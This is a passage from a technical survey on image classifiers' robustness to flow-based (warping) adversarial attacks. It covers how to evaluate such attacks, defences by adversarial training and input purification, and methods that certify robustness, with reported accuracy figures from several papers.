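
An evaluation should start by measuring accuracy without any attack on at least 1,000 randomly chosen test images. At an accuracy near 50%, 1,000 images give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The next step is to check the attack on an undefended classifier of the same design, whose accuracy should fall close to zero on CIFAR-10 at 0.3 pixel.

The next step is to attack the defended classifier using its own gradients. These should pass through the whole system, including any resizing or cleaning of the input. If part of the system blocks the gradients, the attack's low success rate may be due to the blockage, so the tester needs a differentiable substitute for that part or a query-based attack.

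A test should use a range of displacement limits instead of one. For 32-pixel images, limits of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 pixel would cover the range from nearly harmless flows to clearly visible ones. For 224-pixel images, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 pixels would be reasonable. A flow that fools the classifier at one limit is also allowed at every larger limit, so the tester should count it as a success at those limits too. Otherwise, a weaker search at a larger limit can make the classifier appear more robust there than at a smaller one.

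At each limit, the test should run the search from at least five random starting flows and count an image as fooled if any run succeeds. It should record the accuracy after one, two and five starts, then double the number of steps. If accuracy is still falling by more than a percentage point, the search should continue. The test should also include ADef and flows computed on the undefended network. If these transferred flows fool many images that the white-box search missed, the white-box search needs repair.

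In the random-flow control, each image gets as many random flows as the attack had starts, and it counts as fooled if any of them changes its label to a wrong one. Suppose a classifier has 85% accuracy on untouched images, 82% under random flows and 46% under the attack. Then 3 of the 39 points lost could come from blur or ordinary bending, and the other 36 come from choosing the flow. If random flows alone brought accuracy down to 55%, the classifier would have a more basic problem with warped images.

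A good test includes PGD on the same images at the Lp limit used in training, followed by an attack that combines noise with a flow. It records the result for each image, because averages can't show whether two attacks fool the same images. Laidlaw and colleagues' L2-trained ImageNet-100 network had 41.0% accuracy under the L2 attack and 22.8% under bounded stAdv, but it classified only 12.3% of images correctly under all five attacks in their comparison.

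Researchers should publish the attack's settings with the results and state what each percentage is a share of, because one test can produce several different percentages. Zhang and Wang's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 85.7% of untouched images correctly, and 45.6% under the flow attack. It was wrong on 54.4% of all attacked images, but the attack succeeded on 46.8% of the images the network had originally classified correctly.

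## Defending by training and by cleaning the input

The formula for adversarial training accepts any set $S$ of allowed changes, so a defender can include flows in $S$. A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and process each image first to try to remove the attacker's changes. Training has produced real gains, though it usually makes the classifier worse in other ways. Cleaning seems to work well mainly when the attacker doesn't know about it.

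### Training on warped images

Alaifari and colleagues trained copies of their two MNIST networks on images warped by ADef. They then attacked these copies with ADef, at the usual 3-pixel limit, and with PGD noise of up to 0.3. ADef still succeeded on 54.16% of the correctly classified images for MNIST-A and 45.07% for MNIST-B, roughly half its success rate without this training. PGD succeeded on all the correctly classified images. Training on PGD instead reduced ADef's success rate further, to 6.67% for MNIST-A and 20.35% for MNIST-B.

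Zhang and Wang did better on CIFAR-10, training with their projected gradient attack. Their flow-trained network kept 70.8% accuracy under white-box flows of at most 0.3 pixels, about 25 points more than their PGD-trained network. It also labelled 91.0% of untouched images correctly, but only 18.7% of images under PGD noise of 8/255.

The strength of the training attack probably explains much of the difference. ADef stops as soon as the label changes, so its images lie close to the border between two labels. If the wrong label's logit leads the true label's by $m$ and the other labels don't matter, the training loss is

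$$\ln(1+e^{m}),\qquad\text{with slope}\qquad \frac{e^{m}}{1+e^{m}} .$$

When the correct class and a wrong class tie, the loss is 0.69 and its slope is 0.5. When the wrong class leads by 5, the loss is 5.01 and the slope is 0.99. An ADef image lies near a tie, so training on it corrects the network about half as strongly as training on a badly misclassified image, and only at the nearest point where the network fails. Zhang and Wang's attack keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. During training, it took five steps of 0.1 pixel, enough to bring most flow vectors to the limit.

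ADef's search also has no displacement limit. As a network becomes harder to fool, ADef has to bend the digits further and may eventually turn a 4 into something that really looks like a 9. Training on that image with the label 4 would teach the network a mistake.

The two tests also differ in difficulty. As a share of the image's width, ADef's limit is more than ten times Zhang and Wang's, and Zhang and Wang trained at the same limit they tested. So the results don't prove that projected gradient is the better training attack. Proving that would take two copies of one network, one trained on each attack at the same limit, with each copy tested against both attacks. Alaifari and colleagues say their result needs similar tests on ImageNet to be more conclusive.

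Smoothness may matter more for robustness to noise. A smooth flow leaves blank areas blank and moves edges without roughening them, so training on it does not expose the network to faint patterns. Zhang and Wang's flows have no smoothness term and can make edges ragged, which is closer to noise. That may be why their network kept 18.7% accuracy under PGD. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on bounded stAdv, its accuracy was 53.9% under stAdv but 0.1% under noise of 8/255.

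### Training on flow and noise together

A defender who expects both kinds of attack can train on images that combine them. In Zhang and Wang's model, the attacked image is

$$\bar x=x_f+\delta ,$$

where $x_f$ is the warp of $x$ by the flow $f$, and $\delta$ is the noise. No flow vector is longer than 0.3 pixel and no entry of $\delta$ is larger than 8/255. Each step of the attack runs the network twice:

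1. Warp the original image with the current flow, add the current noise, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the flow.
2. Move every flow vector one step along its gradient, and shorten any vector that exceeds the limit.
3. Warp the original again with the new flow, add the same noise as before, and compute the gradient with respect to the noise.
4. Move the noise one step along the sign of its gradient, and clip it to its limit.

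A single pass would compute both gradients from the same image and halve the work. But flow and noise both change pixel values, so their steps can interfere. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel is at 0.50, and it is now at 0.45. Both gradients then point toward a higher value. If the flow step adds 0.10 and the noise step adds 0.03, the pixel ends at 0.58, further from 0.50 than it started. With two passes, the noise gradient is computed after the flow step has raised the pixel to 0.55, so the noise step lowers it to 0.52.

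Running a complete flow attack and then a complete noise attack avoids this clash, but the flow can't adjust to the noise that follows. The two-pass method alternates between flow and noise over several steps, so each can adjust to the other.

Zhang and Wang's joint training picks a random wrong label for each image and uses the attack to push the image towards it. With five attack steps per image, the trained network was 50.4% accurate under PGD and 60.2% under the flow attack. Under the combined attack it was 29.6% accurate, compared with 11.6% after training on noise alone and 13.4% after training on flows alone. Joint training beat noise training by 5.5 points under PGD but was 10.6 points behind flow training under the flow attack.

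Joint training lowered accuracy on untouched images to 76.4%, 9.3 points below the PGD-trained network. It also took longer. Its five two-pass steps and one weight update need 11 passes through the network per image, compared with eight for Zhang and Wang's seven-step PGD training. Zhang and Wang also went through the training set 300 times when training with flows, instead of 100, so joint training needs about four times as many passes in total.

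### The higher one-step figures

Zhang and Wang also trained networks with a single attack step per image, which took much less computation and gave better results. They used one-step joint training for their later comparisons, including this one with the simpler ways of combining flow and noise.

| How training combines flow and noise | Untouched images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Flow | Flow and noise |
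|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow attack, then noise attack | 92.3% | 92.2% | 48.7% | 49.4% | 31.8% |
| Single pass | 91.8% | 95.5% | 32.6% | 44.9% | 23.8% |
| Two passes | 92.1% | 88.7% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

High accuracy in the FGSM column doesn't guarantee robustness to stronger attacks. The network trained with a single pass does better on FGSM images than on untouched ones, yet it keeps only 32.6% accuracy under PGD with the same limit. Like the network trained on one-step noise, it probably has gradient masking, meaning its gradients point a one-step attack in the wrong direction but don't stop a longer one.

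The two-pass version gave by far the best results, but gradient masking makes it hard to say why. If the flow-then-noise version also took one flow step and one noise step, its calculation was almost the same, so the 21-point gap between them under the combined attack is surprising. The networks may differ mainly in how badly training distorted their gradients. A comparison with multi-step training would be more convincing.

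The two-pass network also shows signs of gradient masking. Its accuracy is 88.7% under both white-box FGSM and FGSM images transferred from an undefended network, so access to the two-pass network's gradients gave the one-step attack no advantage. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered its accuracy from 64.0% to 52.7%. Zhang and Wang didn't report flow or combined attacks with 100 steps, so the network's accuracy under those attacks, 68.0% and 53.1%, could also fall with more steps.

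A network given one-step training on noise of only 2/255 and flows of 0.1 pixel kept 68.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 50.4% for multi-step training at the full 8/255. This is surprising because a network seldom resists noise four times larger than its training noise better than a network trained on the larger noise. The one-step network's accuracy fell only to 67.5% after 100 steps, which suggests that PGD had converged. An attack that uses only queries would help settle whether the robustness is real, since it doesn't depend on the network's gradients. Until such an attack is tried, the multi-step figures are the safer guide to joint training.

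On other datasets, the one-step method gained less. On CIFAR-100, it kept 28.6% accuracy under the flow attack, four points more than PGD training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it kept 79.1%, compared with 76.7% for PGD training.

The order of the two changes also matters. Adding the noise before warping gives a different image because interpolation then blurs the noise. A one-step network trained with noise first kept 59.8% accuracy on test images that were warped first and 62.1% on those that had noise added first. The network trained with warping first kept 53.1% and 48.5%, respectively. A tester should therefore try both orders.

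### Adding recolouring

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, introduced an attack that recolours the whole image by one rule, such as making every red pixel slightly lighter. They trained copies of a small CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-32, on this recolouring, on bounded stAdv, on noise of up to 8/255 and on combinations of these, then ran white-box attacks on each copy. They don't give the flow limit for stAdv in pixels.

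| Training | Untouched images | Flow | Noise | Recolouring | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Flow | 82.7% | 26.2% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 84.8% | 16.0% | 30.6% | 50.6% | 2.2% |
| Flow and noise | 82.1% | 21.9% | 35.4% | 42.7% | 4.1% |
| Flow, noise and recolouring | 88.9% | 3.5% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.6% |
| Noise, with TRADES | 84.4% | 26.6% | 53.6% | 59.2% | 5.7% |

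The network trained on flows had almost no resistance to noise and recolouring. The network trained on all three attacks together had 3.6% accuracy when the three were combined. It did worse against flows alone than the network trained only on noise, and it did worse against every attack than TRADES, which also trained only on noise.

The 3.6% figure is better evidence about this way of training than about joint training in general. Half of each training batch consisted of unaltered images, and the network's 88.9% accuracy on such images suggests that it fitted that half and largely failed on the other. Even in the simplest case, noise training, accuracy under noise was only 30.6%. At the same noise limit, the PGD-trained networks of Zhang and Wang and of Laidlaw and colleagues, which were much larger, kept 44.9% and 49.0%.

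The training attack also used fewer iterations than the test attack, 100 instead of 300, but that explains only part of the failure. When Laidlaw and Feizi tested with 100 iterations, the network trained on all three attacks still kept only 8.8% accuracy. They point out that combined attacks have more numbers to optimise and need more iterations, so training on them takes a lot of computation.

A defender can also train the network on several attacks, applying each one separately. Laidlaw and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on CIFAR-10, using L-infinity noise, L2 noise, bounded stAdv and recolouring. Picking one attack at random for each training step gave 1.2% accuracy under bounded stAdv. Averaging the loss over all four attacks gave 20.3%, and training on whichever attack produced the highest loss gave 40.0%. The last two methods multiply the computation needed for training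 by the number of attacks. Random choice avoids this, but a network trained on flows in only a quarter of its steps apparently doesn't learn to resist them.

### Training for attacks that come later

Training a network from scratch for each new attack takes a lot of computation. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) adds a regularisation term to the training loss and tests the networks on a dozen attacks, most of which were not used in training. Increasing the term's weight from 0 to 0.5 raised an L2-trained network's accuracy under bounded stAdv from 0.79% to 17.44%. Accuracy on untouched images fell by only 1.5 points, to 89.57%, and accuracy under L2 noise stayed at about 70%.

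In these tests, regularisation gave noise-trained networks some robustness to flows, but gave flow-trained networks none to L-infinity noise. A network trained on bounded stAdv kept about 56% accuracy under that attack and 0.07% under L-infinity noise, whether the regularisation weight was 0 or 0.5.

For the same networks, measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of flow attack. The L2-trained network without regularisation kept 0.79% accuracy under bounded stAdv but 45.13% under an elastic attack, so testing a defence against only one of the two could make it look either useless or quite good.

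### Training within an LPIPS limit

Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, replaces the Lp ball with the set of images within a given LPIPS distance of the original. The training attack changes pixel values freely and never computes a flow. For each image $x$, it looks for an image $\tilde x$ that makes

$$L(\tilde x)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

as large as possible, where $L$ is the classification loss, $d$ is the LPIPS distance and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. Over ten steps, the attack raises $\lambda$ from 1 towards 10, so the limit becomes stricter as the search goes on.

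Adversarial training with a limit on LPIPS distance can help against flows because LPIPS assigns similar distances to warps and noise that are about equally visible. A moderate LPIPS limit can therefore include many warps that a useful L-infinity limit excludes.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried two versions of PAT, one that measures LPIPS with the network being trained and one that uses a separate AlexNet. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version had 64.5% accuracy under bounded stAdv, compared with 53.9% for the network trained directly on that attack. But this comparison favours PAT, because its training images covered a wider range of changes. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the flow bound in direct training, accuracy at the original bound rose to 76.1%, while accuracy on untouched images fell only from 86.2% to 83.9%. The AlexNet version of PAT had 71.6% accuracy on untouched images.

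On ImageNet-100, direct training was ahead from the start, with 65.3% accuracy under bounded stAdv compared with 51.3% and 39.0% for the two versions of PAT. PAT's advantage is that it also protects against noise. Its networks kept 45.0% and 46.8% accuracy under noise of 4/255, while the flow-trained network kept 2.6%.

PAT's resistance to flows depends heavily on its limit. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, raising the limit from 0.7 to 1.0 increased accuracy under bounded stAdv from 33.2% to 64.5%. The same change lowered accuracy on untouched images from 80.0% to 71.6%, and accuracy under L-infinity noise from 35.5% to 28.7%.

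The training attack doesn't enforce its limit exactly. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a final step that moved every training image back inside the limit, the accuracy of the version without AlexNet under bounded stAdv fell from 46.4% to 17.9%. Much of its resistance to flows evidently came from training images beyond the limit. Anyone who copies the method should measure the LPIPS distances of the training images instead of relying on the configured limit.

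Attacks that stay within an LPIPS limit can still fool PAT networks. The strongest such attack left the two CIFAR-10 networks with 2.1% and 9.8% accuracy.

### Blurring the input

The simplest way to clean an image is to replace each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. Xiao and colleagues applied this filter to stAdv images computed on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. It restored accuracy to between about 45% and 80%, depending on the network. They then ran stAdv on the filter and network together, and the attack succeeded nearly every time.

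The first result is weaker than it sounds, because stAdv's images with $\kappa=0$ lie on the border between two labels, and the filter may have worked simply by disturbing them.

A blur can't return an edge to its old position. In a row of four pixels, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours, and repeating the border values, gives these results:

| Row | Before the filter | After the filter |
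|---|---|---|
| Original | [0, 0, 1, 1] | [0, 0.33, 0.67, 1] |
| Shifted by 0.3 pixel | [0, 0.3, 1, 1] | [0.1, 0.43, 0.77, 1] |

The three-pixel averaging filter spreads a difference of 0.3 at one pixel into differences of 0.1 at three, so the total stays the same. The edge is softer but still 0.3 pixel to the left. Noise that alternates between +0.03 and −0.03 shrinks to a third of its size because neighbouring values cancel. Averaging therefore works better against noise and rough flows than against smooth flows.

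An attacker can easily include the averaging filter in the attack, because averaging is a fixed sum with an exact gradient. The optimiser can then look for a flow that still works after the blur. Removing colour doesn't help either. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy under the flow attack was 0.9%, the same as the colour network's.

### Purifying the input with a diffusion model

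A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes DiffPure, a method that uses a diffusion model to clean images before they reach the classifier. DiffPure adds enough random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise.

The paper claims that DiffPure resists L-infinity noise, L2 noise and StAdv on CIFAR-10, although neither the diffusion model nor the classifier was trained on any of them. It also reports higher accuracy under all three than PAT and other earlier defences against unseen attacks.

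This approach may not suit smooth flows, because the added noise hides faint patterns better than it hides displaced edges. Suppose a full-contrast edge 20 pixels long has moved by 0.3 pixel, and the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaged along the edge, the noise has a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{20}\approx0.045$, while the displacement changes the average by 0.3, so the new position is still clear. The diffusion model will move the edge back only if the new position looks unlikely, and a slightly bent bicycle still looks plausible. A ragged edge is less plausible, so purification should work better on rough flows.

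*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a later purification method, found that more noising steps steadily raised DiffPure's robustness but lowered its accuracy on untouched images. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) adds that DiffPure needs a different noise level for each kind of attack, so a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose the best level.

#### Why the tests are hard to trust

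Including the purifier in a white-box attack is difficult. DiffPure runs its diffusion model dozens of times per image, and *ADBM* explains that storing everything needed for the full gradient takes too much memory. Some testers therefore use BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the real purifier forwards but computes the gradient through a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged. The gradient is inaccurate if that function approximates the purifier poorly.

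The purifier is also harder to attack because it adds different noise each time, so the same image gives a different gradient on every run. An attack can average the gradients from several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging 20 runs cuts the random error by a factor of about 4.5, but the attack then takes 20 times as long.

Lee and Kim examined such tests in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and recommended combining PGD with EOT for more reliable results. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports their finding that AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, may not test these defences effectively. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the earlier robustness gains as overestimated. But the PGD and EOT tests in the 2024 paper use L-infinity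 and L2 noise, so they don't establish how well purification resists flow-based attacks.

The highest published accuracies under StAdv come from a related method that uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* reports 87.50%, 89.45% and 93.55% for three versions. The last figure is about what an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores without any attack. It is more likely that the attack hardly worked than that the method is almost immune to flows, because these models are difficult to attack.

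To check whether the attack is working, a tester should first average more runs until the gradient settles, then raise the flow limit. With a limit of several pixels and no smoothness requirement, a working attack should bring accuracy close to zero. If accuracy stays near 90%, the search is failing. *ADBM* also found that running the diffusion model with the DDIM sampler takes fewer denoising steps without losing much robustness, which makes a defence that uses it easier to attack with full gradients.

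### Choosing a defence

If flows are the only threat, the evidence favours training on flows at a larger limit than the one expected in use. If noise is also a threat, multi-step joint training and PAT are the better choices, though both reduce accuracy on untouched images. A blur or a purifier may stop attackers who don't know about it, but it shouldn't count towards white-box robustness until an attack that accounts for it has failed for reasons other than a flaw in the attack.

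The table covers only trained networks, all under white-box attacks. Flow limits differ between tests, so only rows from the same test are directly comparable.

| Test | Training | Untouched images | Accuracy under flow | Accuracy under L-infinity noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaifari and colleagues, MNIST; flow 3 pixels, noise 0.3 | ADef, MNIST-A | 98.95% | 45.4% | 0% |
| | ADef, MNIST-B | 98.79% | 54.3% | 0% |
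| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-10; flow 0.3 pixel, noise 8/255 | Flow | 91.0% | 70.8% | 18.7% |
| | Flow and noise, multi-step | 76.4% | 60.2% | 50.4% |
| | Flow and noise, one-step | 92.1% | 68.0% (possibly masked) | 52.7% (100 steps) |
| Laidlaw and Feizi, CIFAR-10; flow limit not given in pixels, noise 8/255 | Flow | 82.7% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| | Flow, noise and recolouring | 88.9% | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, CIFAR-10; flow limit not given in pixels, noise 8/255 | Flow | 86.2% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
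| | Flow, doubled bound | 83.9% | 76.1% | 0.2% |
| | Worst of four attacks | 84.0% | 40.0% | 25.7% |
| | PAT, own network | 82.4% | 46.4% | 30.2% |
| | PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 64.5% | 28.7% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, ImageNet-100; flow 0.05 (unit not given), noise 4/255 | Flow | 77.1% | 65.3% | 2.6% |
| | PAT, own network | 72.6% | 51.3% | 45.0% |
| | PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 39.0% | 46.8% |

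## Proving that no allowed flow changes the label

A failed attack doesn't prove that the label is safe, because the attack can miss a flow that changes it. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader et al., 2020) gives an example with an MNIST digit. The paper's attack couldn't change the label when each component of every flow vector was limited to 0.3 pixel. But an exact solver couldn't prove that no allowed flow changed the label, which in this case meant that such a flow existed.

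A certificate is a proof that covers all the allowed flows at once. If the classifier gives an image $x$ the label $c$, the claim to prove is that

$$g(x_f)_c-g(x_f)_i>0$$

for every other label $i$ and every flow $f$ within the limits. Ruoss and colleagues use two limits. No horizontal or vertical displacement may exceed $\delta$ pixels, and neither component may differ by more than $\gamma$ pixels between a pixel and the ones beside, above and below it. The limit on neighbour differences is optional.

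A proof shows that no allowed flow changes the predicted label, but that label may be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best known attack with the same limits on the flow.

### Turning a displacement limit into pixel intervals

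The program first computes the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take. With a limit on each component of the flow, the reading position can be anywhere in a small square around the pixel. For limits of up to 1 pixel, the lines of the pixel grid cut that square into four rectangles. Within each rectangle, the bilinear formula is linear in one component when the other is fixed, so its extremes are at the corners. The four rectangles have nine distinct corners, so checking those nine positions is enough.

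For the vertical edge whose rows are [0, 0, 1, 1], a limit of 0.3 pixel lets pixel 2 take its value from anywhere between positions 1.7 and 2.3. Sampling farther left leaves its value at 0, and sampling farther right raises it to at most 0.3, so its interval is [0, 0.3]. Pixel 3 has the interval [0.7, 1], and the outer two pixels can't change.

Limiting the length of the displacement vector instead of its components changes the set of allowed displacements from a square to a circle, and the most extreme pixel value can then occur partway along an arc. Ruoss and colleagues find it by solving a fourth-degree equation, because an approximate search could miss the extreme and invalidate the proof. For example, a black pixel surrounded by white ones can rise to 0.51 when each component is limited to 0.3 pixel, but only to 0.38 when the vector's length is limited to 0.3 pixel instead.

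These intervals describe exact warps. Saving an image rounds its pixel values, so a proof about saved files needs intervals wider by half a grey level (1/510) at each end.

### Why smoothness needs its own constraints

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label whenever pixel 3 is brighter than pixel 2 by more than 0.5. The intervals guarantee a difference of only $0.7-0.3=0.4$, so the proof fails. Without a smoothness limit, a flow can actually produce this difference by moving pixel 2 right and pixel 3 left. For greyscale images, every combination of values within the intervals then comes from some allowed flow.

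Treating the pixels independently is too pessimistic for smooth flows. Let $a$ and $b$ be the horizontal displacements of pixels 2 and 3, and let $\gamma=0.1$. Pixel 2 reaches 0.3 only if $a=0.3$, which forces $b$ to be at least 0.2 and leaves pixel 3 at 1. The true minimum difference is 0.7.

To use this in a proof, the program has to connect pixel values to displacements. It does so with linear bounds, which are planes when both components matter. In this example, pixel 2 is never above $0.15+0.5a$ and pixel 3 is never below $0.85+0.5b$. Subtracting gives

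$$x_3-x_2\;\ge\;0.7+0.5\,(b-a).$$

Without a neighbour limit, $b-a$ can be as low as −0.6, and the bound is 0.4 again. With the limit, $b-a$ can't go below −0.1, so the bound is 0.65 and the proof succeeds. This bound is slightly below the true minimum of 0.7 because straight lines only approximate the bend in the interpolation at zero displacement.

Using a separate interval for each colour channel makes the bounds somewhat loose, even without a smoothness limit. At an edge between pure red and pure blue, a pixel can gain blue only by losing red, but the intervals also allow full red together with some blue. Ruoss and colleagues sampled 10,000 flows per image with a limit of 1 pixel and found that the intervals spanned by the sampled values filled about 99% of the computed intervals' volume. This confirms that the ends of the computed intervals are nearly reachable, but comparing intervals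 with each other can't detect impossible colour combinations.

### What the deterministic proofs achieve

Ruoss and colleagues used two methods to carry the pixel bounds through the network. DeepPoly keeps one upper and one lower linear bound for every neuron, which is fast but loses precision at each layer. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is exact for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It can take very long, so they stopped it after 5 minutes per image, or 10 for their largest network. When the neighbour limit applies, MILP is no longer exact, because the linear bounds on the pixels are approximations.

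The table shows the share of 100 test images that each method certified and the average time per image.

| Network and its test accuracy | $\delta$ (pixels) | $\gamma$ (pixels) | DeepPoly | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network, 97.5% | 0.3 | none | 51%, 1 s | 97%, 28 s |
| | 0.3 | 0.1 | 78%, 8 s | 98%, 55 s |
| | 0.5 | none | 0%, 1 s | 76%, 97 s |
| | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7%, 10 s | 85%, 77 s |
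| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional network, 43.6% | 0.3 | none | 51%, 0.4 s | 56%, 90 s |
| | 0.3 | 0.1 | 53%, 83 s | 60%, 339 s |
| | 0.5 | none | 29%, 1 s | 34%, 215 s |
| | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30%, 94 s | 42%, 353 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with 108,000 neurons, 27.7% | 0.4 | none | 72%, 77 s | 87%, 446 s |
| | 0.4 | 0.1 | 76%, 394 s | 89%, 1,168 s |

These rates aren't certified accuracies, because the ResNet labels only 27.7% of test images correctly, yet MILP certified up to 89%. The rates either include wrong labels that no allowed flow can change, or cover only the images the network labels correctly. Either way, the ResNet's certified accuracy in the last row is between about 17% and 28%, assuming the 100 images are typical.

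The CIFAR-10 networks have low accuracy because they were trained with methods that make a network easy to verify against pixel noise. These methods limit how much the network's outputs can vary, which greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ruoss and colleagues instead trained the MNIST network in the table on flow attacks.

The neighbour limit can make the results look better than they are. For the small MNIST network at $\delta=0.4$, DeepPoly certified 6% of images without a neighbour limit, 40% with $\gamma=0.1$ and 77% with $\gamma=0.001$. But at $\gamma=0.001$, each displacement component can differ by at most 0.054 pixel between opposite corners of the image, so the proof covers little more than shifts of the whole image.

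A neighbour limit is also stricter about isolated jumps than stAdv's smoothness penalty. A certificate with $\gamma=0.1$ excludes any flow with even one jump of 0.2 pixel, so an stAdv image can have a low penalty and still fall outside the certificate.

Ruoss and colleagues didn't certify any ImageNet networks. Computing the intervals for an ImageNet photograph took at most 0.02 seconds and the linear bounds 236 seconds, so the main obstacle to certification is the network. They write that normally trained ImageNet networks aren't provably robust and that adversarially trained ones have very low certifiable accuracy.

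### Averaging over random flows

Randomised smoothing avoids tracing bounds through the network. The usual version adds random noise to the pixel values many times and averages the classifier's outputs. The average can change only gradually as the input changes, so a clear lead for one label guarantees that it stays ahead within some radius. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, randomise the flow instead. If $h$ gives the class probabilities of the original network, their smoothed classifier is

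$$\hat h(x,f)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[h(x_{f+\epsilon})\big],$$

where every number in the random flow $\epsilon$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the smoothed probability of the top label at zero flow and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The top label stays the same for every flow that satisfies

$$\sqrt{\sum_p\|f_p\|_2^2}\;\le\;R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

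Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal random number stays below with probability $p$.

If $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R=1.28\,\sigma$. Alfarra and colleagues express $\sigma$ in grid units. On a CIFAR-10 image, $\sigma=0.1$ is 1.6 pixels, which gives a radius of about 2.05 pixels.

That sounds large, but the radius limits the L2 norm of the whole flow field. If all 1,024 pixels move equally far, each can move only $2.05/\sqrt{1024}=0.064$ pixel. Covering every flow with a displacement limit of 0.3 pixel takes a radius of $0.3\times32=9.6$ pixels. A 2-pixel shift of the whole image needs 64. (Alfarra and colleagues print a formula that gives 45, but two pixels at each of 1,024 positions give 64.)

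Low-dimensional flows avoid this problem. If the program randomises only the two numbers that define a shift, the same probabilities and $\sigma$ certify a shift of the whole image by 2.05 pixels. The table gives the best certified accuracy in each case, for networks trained on the same kind of deformation.

| What the program randomises | Numbers to randomise | Certified range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
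|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | Up to 10 degrees | 98.4% | 91.8% | 39% |
| Shift | 2 | Up to 5 pixels | 99.2% | 88.8% | 48.2% |
| Free flow | 1,568 (MNIST) or 2,048 (CIFAR-10) | L2 norm up to 5 pixels | 31.0% | 51.1% | not reported |

Alfarra and colleagues also tried flows made of a few broad waves, described by eight numbers. These flows include gentle ripples that no rotation or stretch can produce. At a radius of 0.2, certified accuracy was 91.7% on MNIST and 69.5% on CIFAR-10. This radius limits the wave coefficients, so it has no simple equivalent in pixels.

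For free flows, a larger $\sigma$ increases the radius but scrambles the image. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at a radius of 10 pixels, enough for any flow limited to 0.3 pixel, is 42.35%. It uses a $\sigma$ of 0.7, or 11.2 pixels, with each pixel moving independently. This leaves hardly any shapes intact, so the classifier probably relies mostly on the image's overall colours. MNIST images have no colour, and certified accuracy on them is at most 6.3%, worse than always guessing the same digit, even at a radius of 8 pixels, which is slightly less than a 0.3-pixel limit requires.

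The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who submit an image that is already warped, as real attackers usually do. This restriction matters more for anyone testing against stAdv or a similar attack. The formula adds the attacker's flow to the random flow, then warps the original image once. If the submitted image is already warped, the program warps it a second time, which blurs it further and reads the attacker's flow at randomly displaced positions. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker can only alter the parameters of the deformation, which they consider relevant to simulators and generative models. The 42.35% is therefore not a lower bound on accuracy against submitted warped images. The proofs of Ruoss and colleagues do cover such images.

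The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the program has to estimate the probabilities. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, writes the radius with a lower confidence bound for $p_A$ and an upper one for $p_B$. Alfarra and colleagues used 100,000 random flows per image and accepted a failure probability of 0.001. They report that certifying free flows on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 took 9.06 seconds, apparently per image.

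### Stability built into the architecture

A third approach is to design image features that change little under any smooth flow. The magnitudes of an image's Fourier frequencies don't change when the image shifts, but *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) shows that they are unstable under stretching. A 1% stretch turns a pattern of 100 stripes across the image into one of 99, which is a different frequency, and the change is larger for finer patterns.

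Mallat's scattering transform groups frequencies into broad bands, so 99 and 100 stripes fall into the same one. It filters the image with wavelets, which are short ripples of different sizes and directions, takes absolute values, and repeats this over several layers. At each layer it also averages the results over a window of width $A$. For an image $x$ and $m$ layers, the features satisfy

$$\|S(x_f)-S(x)\|\le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(\frac{\|f\|_\infty}{A}+\ell\,\|\nabla f\|_\infty+\|Hf\|_\infty\right).$$

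The first term is the largest displacement divided by the window width. The second is the steepest change in the flow from place to place, multiplied by a logarithmic factor $\ell$ that is at least 1. The third measures how abruptly that steepness changes. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the image or the flow.

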